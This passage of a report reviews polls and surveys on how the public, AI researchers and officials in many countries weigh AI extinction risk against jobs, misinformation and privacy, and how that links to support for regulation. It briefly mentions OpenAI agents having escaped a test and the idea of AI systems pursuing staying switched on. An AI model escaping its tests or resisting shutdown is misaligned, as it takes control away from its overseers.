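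A better explanation is that people see no connection between the warnings and their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same idea to explain why *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, could move the American public in 1983. Two cities had already suffered nuclear attacks, and millions of viewers remembered the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once something similar to what they describe has happened.

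Focus groups from summer 2026 give some support to this. The research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed like mere speculation to them.

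This is limited evidence, because the groups were small and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, the new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm was also looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. In both months the script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before turning to catastrophe, and listeners evidently didn't find it strange to worry about both.

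People may rank extinction low because they think it improbable, as the participants in Zurich's experiments did, which would be a simpler explanation than a psychological barrier. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, suggests that people are able to think about the subject. Participants considered preventing human extinction a priority for society and wanted far more resources devoted to it. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 5%.

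People who refused to think about death would not give these answers. The answers also fit polls in which most Americans express concern but few rank AI first. If people rank extinction low mainly because they think it is unlikely, campaigners would have to persuade them that it is more likely, and gentler wording would help little.

### An hour with the argument

An audience at Harvard University gave such estimates in the same survey before and after an event where they heard the full case. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke there on 11 March 2026. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares published the results together, so Soares helped analyse a survey that measured his own persuasiveness.

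*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if nobody did much to restrain AI companies. The median answer rose from the 40% to 60% range to the 60% to 80% range, and the average rose by about 6 percentage points. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

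The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | No change | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

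People who knew little changed their answers most, probably because the others had heard the arguments before. There were too few self-described experts to draw any conclusion about them, since the fall in their group comes from two people. The averages are also rough, because respondents chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, and in the middle of the scale a move to the next range counts as 20 points.

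The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book that predicts the death of everyone on Earth. Even before the talk, 93% of them agreed with the Statement on AI Risk, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Someone inclined to push away thoughts of death would probably not have come, so the event can't show how such people would react.

The survey had no comparison group either, and some people may have raised their estimates because it seemed the right thing to do after hearing the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise was closer to 4 points than to 6. Kestin and Soares mention most of these problems. They did not ask the audience again a month later.

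They also did not ask about any nearer-term harm. Newcomers who left the hall thinking extinction much more likely may have become more or less worried about scams and lost jobs. An hour of argument is a much stronger intervention than five headlines, and no study has yet tested the distraction hypothesis with anything that strong.

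## Do publics in different countries weigh the risks differently?

People in rich Western countries tend to be more pessimistic about AI than people in Asia, Africa and Latin America, but they are not more afraid of losing control of it. In a 30-country survey from 2025, Indonesians were the most likely to see a real threat in an AI system escaping human control, and Germans and Swedes were the least likely. No country had more people who saw a real threat in loss of control than in hacking or disinformation. No published survey seems to have asked people outside the West to choose between extinction, lost jobs and access to AI as concerns.

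### Six Western countries

Politico's September 2026 poll, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, also covered Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. According to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, the share was between 55% and 65% in every country, while 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or nonexistent. Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, gives 62.3% for France and notes that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried. The 65% must therefore be from Britain or Canada, so Americans were not the most worried, even though most of that month's warnings came from American companies.

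Americans chose the most alarmed answer more often than average. In the United States, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries. If that average gives each country equal weight, the other five averaged about 11%.

About 26% chose "moderate". Without them, the average share who saw a serious risk would be between 29% and 39%, so the French headline about a "real" risk is slightly overstated. Support for slowing AI development was also similar across the six publics, at 45% to 51%.

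### Liking AI and fearing it

A Gallup survey published the same week seems to suggest otherwise. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In 25 of those, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18 a majority expected it to be good for their country.

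The two results are compatible, because a person can like AI and still think it dangerous. Gallup's researchers met such people when they tested draft questions on 48 participants in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes a South African who was proud of ChatGPT and called it the 15th employee of his company, but who was also uneasy about job losses in his country and said "This thing is gonna kill us". Gallup had tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, but so many objected to the choice that it now asks a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling.

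The question format probably makes a large difference. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on a 25-country survey that asked people whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life. Futurism reports that no more than 30% were mainly excited in any country. Pew and Gallup surveyed different countries in different years, but Gallup also lets people say they are both happy and worried, while Pew asks them to weigh one feeling against the other. Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) summarises a 32-country study in which excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, often in the same people.

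The feelings Gallup measured and the excitement Pew measured have little to do with extinction, since a person can be cheerful about a chatbot that helps with homework without having any view on superintelligence.

### Loss of control beside hacking and disinformation

The polling company Ipsos has the best data for comparing loss of control with nearer-term harms. It surveyed 23,586 adults under 75 online in 30 countries in September and October 2025 for *Ipsos World Affairs & Security Report 2025* (Bricker, 2025). Respondents rated how real ten threats were over the next twelve months, including an AI-based defence system "becoming a threat to humanity by breaking free of human control".

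The table shows the share who called each threat very or somewhat real, where AI ranked among the ten, and how many were confident that their government could respond if such a system broke free.

| Country | AI breaking free | Hacking | Disinformation | AI's rank among ten threats | Confident in government response to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 79% | 85% | 85% | 4th | 68% |
| South Africa | 72% | 83% | 79% | Joint 6th | 45% |
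| Thailand | 72% | 88% | 87% | 10th | 53% |
| Singapore | 71% | 84% | 77% | Joint 5th | 61% |
| United States | 64% | 82% | 82% | 10th | 47% |
| Brazil | 62% | 70% | 75% | Joint 5th | 42% |
| Britain | 62% | 84% | 85% | 9th | 40% |
| Canada | 60% | 79% | 79% | Joint 6th | 42% |
| India | 57% | 58% | 57% | Joint 6th | 70% |
| Japan | 57% | 73% | 74% | Joint 9th | 40% |
| France | 56% | 81% | 83% | Joint 7th | 32% |
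| Spain | 56% | 83% | 79% | Joint 8th | 37% |
| Germany | 51% | 79% | 82% | 9th | 36% |
| Sweden | 51% | 83% | 84% | Joint 6th | 43% |
| 30-country average | 62% | 77% | 77% | Joint 6th | 44% |

Germans were less worried than most in both this survey and Politico's. The French were as worried as the Spanish in this survey but much closer to the Americans in Politico's, so small differences between countries probably don't mean much.

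A country's percentage and its ranking can give opposite impressions. Thais were far more likely than Swedes to call an escaped AI a real threat, yet it ranked last of the ten threats in Thailand and joint sixth in Sweden. At least 72% of Thais called each of the ten a real threat, while Swedish answers ranged from 35% for war with another country to 84% for disinformation. The ranking is a better guide to how people weigh one risk against another because it compares answers from the same people.

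The AI item is only a rough proxy for existential risk because it concerns a military system within a year. Someone who expects a company to lose control of a superintelligence in 2030 could answer no, while someone thinking of a drone that attacks the wrong village might answer yes. Average concern barely changed in the 20 countries that Ipsos surveyed in all three years, at 57% in 2023, 58% in 2024 and 59% in 2025.

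### Jobs, privacy and everything else

Ipsos did not list jobs among its risks, but YouGov asked about them in its August 2025 survey of nine Western countries, in which 9% to 16% named robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. Between 45% and 66% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, by far the most common answer in every country. As in the American polls, people feared for others more than for themselves. Only 16% to 27% of workers were worried about their current job.

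Outside the West, the closest comparison comes from *Existential threats* by The Elders, a group of former world leaders. The group commissioned a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. It found that 81% worried about automation taking jobs and 80% feared cyberattacks that use AI, while 60% considered AI a significant threat. More people considered climate change (76%) and pandemics (71%) significant threats. However, people may worry about job losses without considering a whole technology a significant threat, so the 21-point gap may exaggerate the difference in concern.

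In a 16-country survey, 84% of respondents were concerned about their privacy online (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025, *Ipsos Global Survey*). Almost four in ten thought AI would compromise their privacy, rising to 51% in North America. About half trusted task-specific AI such as translation software, but fewer trusted AI when the question mentioned "super intelligence". So people do react to the idea of a much more powerful AI, though this doesn't show that they fear it more than the loss of their data.

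In a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, Public First found that job loss, loss of human control and misuse were all among the most common fears about AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of respondents put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. AI was a much less prominent concern in June 2025, when Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, Britain, France, Germany and Poland and found that it ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The difference doesn't show that AI rose up the list, because Public First asked about the coming years rather than the present, and in different countries.

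### Why richer countries are gloomier

In Public First's survey, Nigerians were the most positive about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative. Hampson and colleagues similarly found that three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trusted AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe.

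They think people in emerging economies see AI as a way to get healthcare, banking and public services, while people in rich countries associate it with job losses, bias and disinformation. This is plausible, because a chatbot that gives decent medical advice is a clear gain in a town without a doctor but may look like a threat to jobs in a city with plenty of doctors.

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people across countries had similar views of AI's risks, but half of those in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones. Countries seem to differ most in how much good people expect from AI.

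In the five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed, people on lower incomes were more worried than richer people, so being poor doesn't in itself make people optimistic. The researchers suggest that many poorer people see AI as part of an economic system that already treats them badly. A poor person in France and a middle-class person in Nigeria may have similar incomes but very different expectations of what new technology will do for them.

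Experience with AI could matter too. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". But across the nine countries YouGov surveyed, use of AI varied much less than opinion of it. Between 54% and 71% of respondents in each country had used AI for personal reasons, while net opinion of its effect on job security ranged from -56 points in Britain to +10 in Spain.

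Trust in government might explain optimism about AI, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Southeast Asians are both the most hopeful and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. But this trust doesn't seem to reduce fears of losing control of AI. Across the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, confidence in the government's response and belief in the threat tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.46 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Indonesians are near the top on both measures, and Germans are well below average on both.

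There is better evidence that people in English-speaking countries are more pessimistic about AI. In YouGov's survey, 31% to 36% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the US expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 14% to 27% in the other five countries. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons think AI already harms society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans.

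The Ipsos data show a similar gap for loss of control. In the six rich countries where most people speak English (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland), an average of 61% saw an escaped AI as a real threat, compared with 55% in the nine continental European countries. The two groups were almost equal on disinformation, at 79% and 80%, so the English speakers were not more alarmed about everything. They may have heard more of the debate about AI escaping control, much of which takes place in English, but that can't be the main reason people fear it, because Indonesians, Thais and Colombians all saw more of a threat than Americans did.

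### China, India and Africa

The largest gap in the evidence is China, and a treaty on superintelligence could hardly work without it. There are no good comparative data on how Chinese people weigh extinction from AI against threats to jobs or privacy. Ipsos, Public First and The Elders left China out of their surveys. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, describes people in China and India as often more optimistic about AI than Americans or Britons. But The Elders, drawing on older research, report that 79% of Chinese respondents thought AI development should pause. Without the wording and sample behind that figure, it is impossible to tell whether the two findings conflict. The studies in *Beliefs about the end of humanity* did include Chinese participants, but their most striking results concern extinction from any cause, not AI specifically.

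India appears in most of the surveys, but its results are hard to trust. The share of Indians in the Ipsos survey who saw an escaped AI as a real threat fell from 72% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while the shares for hacking and disinformation fell by 15 and 16 points. Indians are unlikely to have become so much less worried about three unrelated dangers at once. In 2025, all ten threats also scored between 56% and 62%. That could happen if many respondents gave the same answer to every question, or if Ipsos reached a different mix of people from the year before.

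Differences in awareness also make countries hard to compare. About half of adults in Japan, Germany and France told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Many of those who had heard less would have had to form an opinion when asked.

South Africa is the only African country in the surveys by Ipsos and The Elders. Public First also covered Nigeria, and Hampson and colleagues included Kenya. None of these surveys shows how Africans weigh extinction from AI against nearer-term harms, and most African countries have no data on this at all. Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026, which should fill some gaps, but its questions cover awareness, use and feelings. The 2019 World Risk Poll, conducted three years before ChatGPT's release, also reached many poorer countries. It found that 41% of respondents expected AI mostly to help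 people in their country over the next 20 years, while 30% expected it mostly to harm them.

### Translation, samples and politeness

Even a carefully translated question can change its meaning, because the words for "threat", "moderate" and "concerned" may be stronger or weaker in another language. The term "AI" is also a problem, because most people in Gallup's test interviews took it to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup now names tools that are familiar in each country. Someone who pictures a chatbot will find it harder to imagine AI destroying humanity than someone who pictures an autonomous weapon.

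Online surveys miss people who have no internet access. This matters little in Sweden, but in India or Indonesia it excludes many poor and rural people, who may have less to gain from AI or may never have heard of it. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia and several other countries to reach this group, and by telephone in most richer countries. Using different methods makes the results harder to compare, because people may be more polite to an interviewer in their home than to one on the phone.

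Gallup asks about attitudes to AI only among people who have heard of it. If half the adults in a country have heard of AI and 60% of that half expect it to improve their lives, they are a majority of those asked but only 30% of all adults.

Agreement bias, the habit of saying yes out of politeness, may also be stronger in some countries. People in those countries will appear more worried about every danger and perhaps more confident in their government. This might explain some of the correlation in the Ipsos data. Forced-choice questions would avoid most of the problem, but few pollsters have asked such questions about AI outside the West.

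### What people outside the rich West put first

The surveys suggest that people in developing countries, like those in rich ones, see more danger in nearer-term harms than in AI escaping control. Job loss and cyberattacks ranked highest in The Elders' survey. Hacking ranked above AI escaping control in every developing country Ipsos covered, though by only one point in India.

Several governments of developing countries have put access to AI ahead of safety, and their citizens' optimism about AI suggests that many of them would agree. But no survey shows this, because pollsters have asked people what they fear and expect from AI without asking whether they would accept more danger in return for more access.

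Politico's poll can't show that most of humanity fears extinction from AI, because the countries it covers have only about 8% of the world's population. The Ipsos survey covers much more of the world, but its 30-country average gives New Zealand, with about 5 million people, as much weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Indonesia and South Africa had two of the highest levels of concern about losing control of AI in the Ipsos survey, so the fear isn't peculiar to the West.

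## Do experts and officials weigh the risks as the public does?

Experts and officials rank the risks much as the public does, putting misuse and false information well ahead of extinction. They differ more from the public on how likely a disaster is. In 2023, American voters thought existential catastrophes from AI more likely than experts did, but in 2026, experts thought a much smaller disaster far more likely than the public did.

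### Likelihood and impact

Worry about a harm depends on both its likelihood and its severity, and Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023 they surveyed AI experts and US registered voters on 18 scenarios in seven classes: economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential. The existential class contained extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and an AI that overrides governments to rule in a way most people would reject. For each scenario, respondents used one slider to rate the chance of it happening "in the next decade or two" and another to rate its impact, from negligible to catastrophic.

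The results form a risk matrix, a chart with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Suppose people give a loss of privacy a 60% chance and an impact of 50 out of 100, and a collapse of civilisation a 30% chance and an impact of 100. Multiplying the two numbers gives 30 in both cases, so a single score would treat the harms as equal, but the matrix places them far apart. It also shows whether two groups disagree about a harm's likelihood or its impact, and so whether they need to discuss its possible causes or its consequences.

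Voters and experts both rated existential risks as much less likely than the other risks but more damaging. Voters rated the risks in general as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and they were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons. They also thought existential risks were more likely than experts did, but in the study's statistical model, this disagreement was less than half as large as the difference the two groups together saw between existential risks and the others.

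More than half of each group wanted treaties and international or non-governmental organisations to manage most of the risks, rather than companies or national governments. Voters were keener than experts to slow AI down.

The samples were small. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences and offered each a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, but only 120 agreed to take part. The voter sample had 396 people, and heavy weighting made it about as informative as a random sample of 140.

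### When experts expect more than the public

A German study used a wider set of scenarios. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it was overall.

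In the German study, experts gave higher probabilities than the public did. They also saw less risk and more benefit, and gave risk less weight against benefit when judging a development overall. The higher probabilities don't contradict the American result, because every American scenario was a harm, while the German list included many welcome developments. Experts may simply expect AI to do more of everything. The two groups agreed fairly well about AI in medical diagnosis and in crime, and less well about AI deciding court cases or making political decisions. Each person rated only 15 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each one, too few to compare individual scenarios closely.

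A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), found experts more pessimistic than the public about a specific harm. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

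That is a low threshold for more than 20 years. One faulty control system in a power grid could be enough to meet it. Errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were among the causes forecasters mentioned most. Experts probably know of more ways for such an accident to happen.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), another direct comparison, found the public more worried than AI researchers. It reported that 59% of the public and 46% of researchers agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. That question is too narrow to reveal much about views on extinction risk in general.

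### What AI researchers say about extinction

The best-known estimate comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a survey of 2,778 researchers led by the research group AI Impacts in October 2023. The survey asked them to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% between five possible long-run results for humanity. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad" results such as human extinction. The average was 9%, and 38% of researchers gave at least 10%. The median answers to three more direct questions about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, were 5% or 10%.

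Yet when about half of the researchers rated how much concern 11 AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion ranked second, at 79%, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked 4,260 researchers an open question in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

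The 3% for existential risk is a real result, but it depends on how the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these come to about 10%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is close to the share for malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more researchers worried about control or alignment than about existential risk by name.

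The team also gave researchers a list of harms taken from a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% of the public.

The newest expert estimates, from the Forecasting Research Institute, are of the chance that by 2100 AI will kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put this chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it matches the best humans at mental and physical work by then. The chance of extinction should be lower.

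### How a 5% chance can come second to misinformation

Suppose a researcher gives AI a 5% chance of eventually causing extinction and thinks a fifth of that risk falls in the next ten years, which makes the chance for the decade 1%. The same researcher is practically certain that AI will spread false information during the decade, because it already does. When asked which harm is most pressing, the researcher names false information because it is much more likely.

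A researcher can consistently put the chance of extinction at 5% and still rank misinformation as the bigger concern, but not if they rank harms by expected deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 410 million deaths on average, and hardly anyone expects misinformation to kill that many. Researchers who put misinformation first must care more about how soon or how certain a harm is, or about what they can do to prevent it, or else they don't take their own 5% estimate very literally.

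An earlier study gives some reason to suspect the last of these. One group of respondents gave chances of extinction almost a million times lower when shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". In *FAQ*, a defence of the AI Impacts survey, Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

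Researchers who are most concerned about misinformation may still want existential risk addressed. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents thought society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, though that category also includes work on present harms.

### Who counts as an expert

The surveys of researchers define an expert differently, and most of the people they invited did not answer.

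| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Experts who answered | Share of those invited | A result on extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | About 15% | Median chance of 5% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Authors at three machine learning conferences | 120 | 1.5% | Existential risks less likely than voters thought |
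| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers in an online repository | 4,260 | 4.3% | 3% named existential risk as their main worry |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Mostly conference authors, plus students and safety researchers | 111 | 10% | 43% thought catastrophic risks generally overstated |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The table's figure is 4.3% because it includes only people whose answers the researchers analysed.

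A low response rate distorts a survey most when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Grace argues that such a difference did not produce the 5% figure. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried activists did not create the result. Nearly 1,600 published AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, whatever the other invited researchers believe.

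Critics object more to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part because, he said, the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as if they could foresee the future, and say the survey's approach leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The complaint about other ways of thinking is partly unfair, since the survey also asked about bias, inequality and false information. The critics have a point about forecasting, and Grace and colleagues accept that expertise in AI may not give researchers any special skill at prediction.

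People who know machine learning may also not know the arguments that AI could cause extinction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63% of experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on, or had only heard the name. The least concerned experts knew least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may have made the others worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them.

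Estimates of the risk from AI can differ greatly between groups. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey, mostly of junior AI professionals, in which three-quarters of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert in the same study said 3%.

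### What officials fear

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Asked about the years 2025 to 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. Only 17% expected it to create jobs in their area, while 48% expected it to reduce them.

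The share of them who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. But 52% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

National security officials have since answered questions about catastrophe itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners and experts, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 36% had worked for the State Department and 17% had experience in Congress, as members, as staff or in a support agency. Most respondents (72%) put hostile misuse of AI among the top three threats to US national security, and automated disinformation came next.

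A third of them expected humans to lose control of AI irreversibly within ten years, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least 10 million people (about 0.1% of the world's population).

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 61% of respondents thought the risk of catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Only 40% put the risk at 5% or more, so a good number of the 61% must set their limit below 5%.

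The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey, and people who agree to answer 70 questions about AI probably take it more seriously than colleagues who decline. But the survey closed before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test. It also covers only one country, so it doesn't cover the diplomats who would negotiate a treaty with the United States.

### Is the public misinformed, or are experts complacent?

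Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer two explanations for voters' higher estimates but say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Voters may exaggerate the risks because subjects such as terrorism are vivid and frightening, or experts may play down the risks because they are helping to cause them.

Many researchers favour the first explanation. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% thought that public concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But the public does not rate every danger higher than experts do. It put the chance of a deadly or very costly AI accident at barely half the experts' figure. A tendency to choose middling answers could also make people overestimate unlikely dangers and underestimate likely ones. No one can check whether the public's or the experts' estimates of extinction risk are closer to the truth.

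If self-interest shaped experts' views, researchers in companies should be less worried than those in universities. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none of them named its environmental effects as their main worry. But they were slightly more worried about jobs than university researchers were, and existential risk was the main worry of about 3% of each group. Two-thirds of all the researchers surveyed thought that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. University researchers' careers and grants also depend on AI, so the comparison can't rule out a bias that both groups share.

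Experts' greater hopes for AI probably explain more of the gap. In studies of many technologies, people who see large benefits tend to see smaller risks, and the German experts fit this pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey in which 41% of AI scientists, but only 21% of the public, saw both high risks and high benefits. Someone who sees both can take a 5% chance of catastrophe seriously and still want AI development to continue, while someone who expects little from AI has less reason to accept any risk.

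## Does fear of extinction become support for international rules?

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI even if they slow its development, and support is stronger among people who see AI as risky. But no study seems to have shown that this support comes from fear of extinction rather than fear of job loss or false information. Seeing AI as risky also makes much less difference to whether people prefer international rules to national ones. Most of the AI questions on American ballots in November 2026 were about data centres near voters' homes.

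### Slowing, stopping or setting standards

American support for a ban or a pause depends heavily on the alternative. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies advanced AI, describes a survey on 10 and 11 June that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. According to the institute's summary, *The AI Safety Majority*, only 21% chose a ban on more powerful systems over mandatory safety standards, but 63% chose a temporary ban over no rules at all.

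The options on offer also affected the answers in September. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies in the US should do. 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico's poll offered a pause or continued development, and 48% chose the pause, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). Some of them would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one. Politico's question also gave a reason for pausing, that existing systems are already advanced enough, so people could agree without being afraid.

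Quinnipiac University runs its own polls, and Politico is a news organisation. Two other pollsters in the table have more of a stake in the subject. The Future of Life Institute (2025) campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The other is Bryson Gillette, a communications firm. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes its survey of 1,000 registered voters.

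| Poll of Americans | Policy or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | What AI companies in the US should do (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing or continuing development of more advanced AI | 48% pause, 31% continue |
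| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no rules | 63% ban, 17% no rules |
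| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds support |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three-quarters support |

Mandatory standards are the most popular policy, and the 86% support is fairly convincing because Quinnipiac's question mentioned a downside. In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the US to establish "guardrails", but that word doesn't refer to any particular policy. Support for an immediate pause and support for slow development add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of Americans must support both. They may want the pause first, or they may approve of anything that sounds careful.

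Support for a pause has not clearly grown since the first wave of warnings. The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, reports that 58% to 61% of Americans backed a pause on some AI development when YouGov asked in 2023. Support was 51% when Rethink Priorities then repeated the question but said that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter calling for a pause. Politico's 2026 poll found 48% support, but it used a different question, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline. There is no sign of a surge either, even though Politico ran its poll in the middle of the September alarm.

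### Falling behind other countries

None of these results is about an agreement with other countries. People argue for one partly because they fear that a country that holds back alone will lose its lead, and Americans are divided about how much that would matter. In Politico's poll, 43% would accept the US falling behind other countries for safer AI, while 37% would accept the risk to stay ahead. The 6-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce in a sample of about 2,000, but a fifth of respondents chose neither side.

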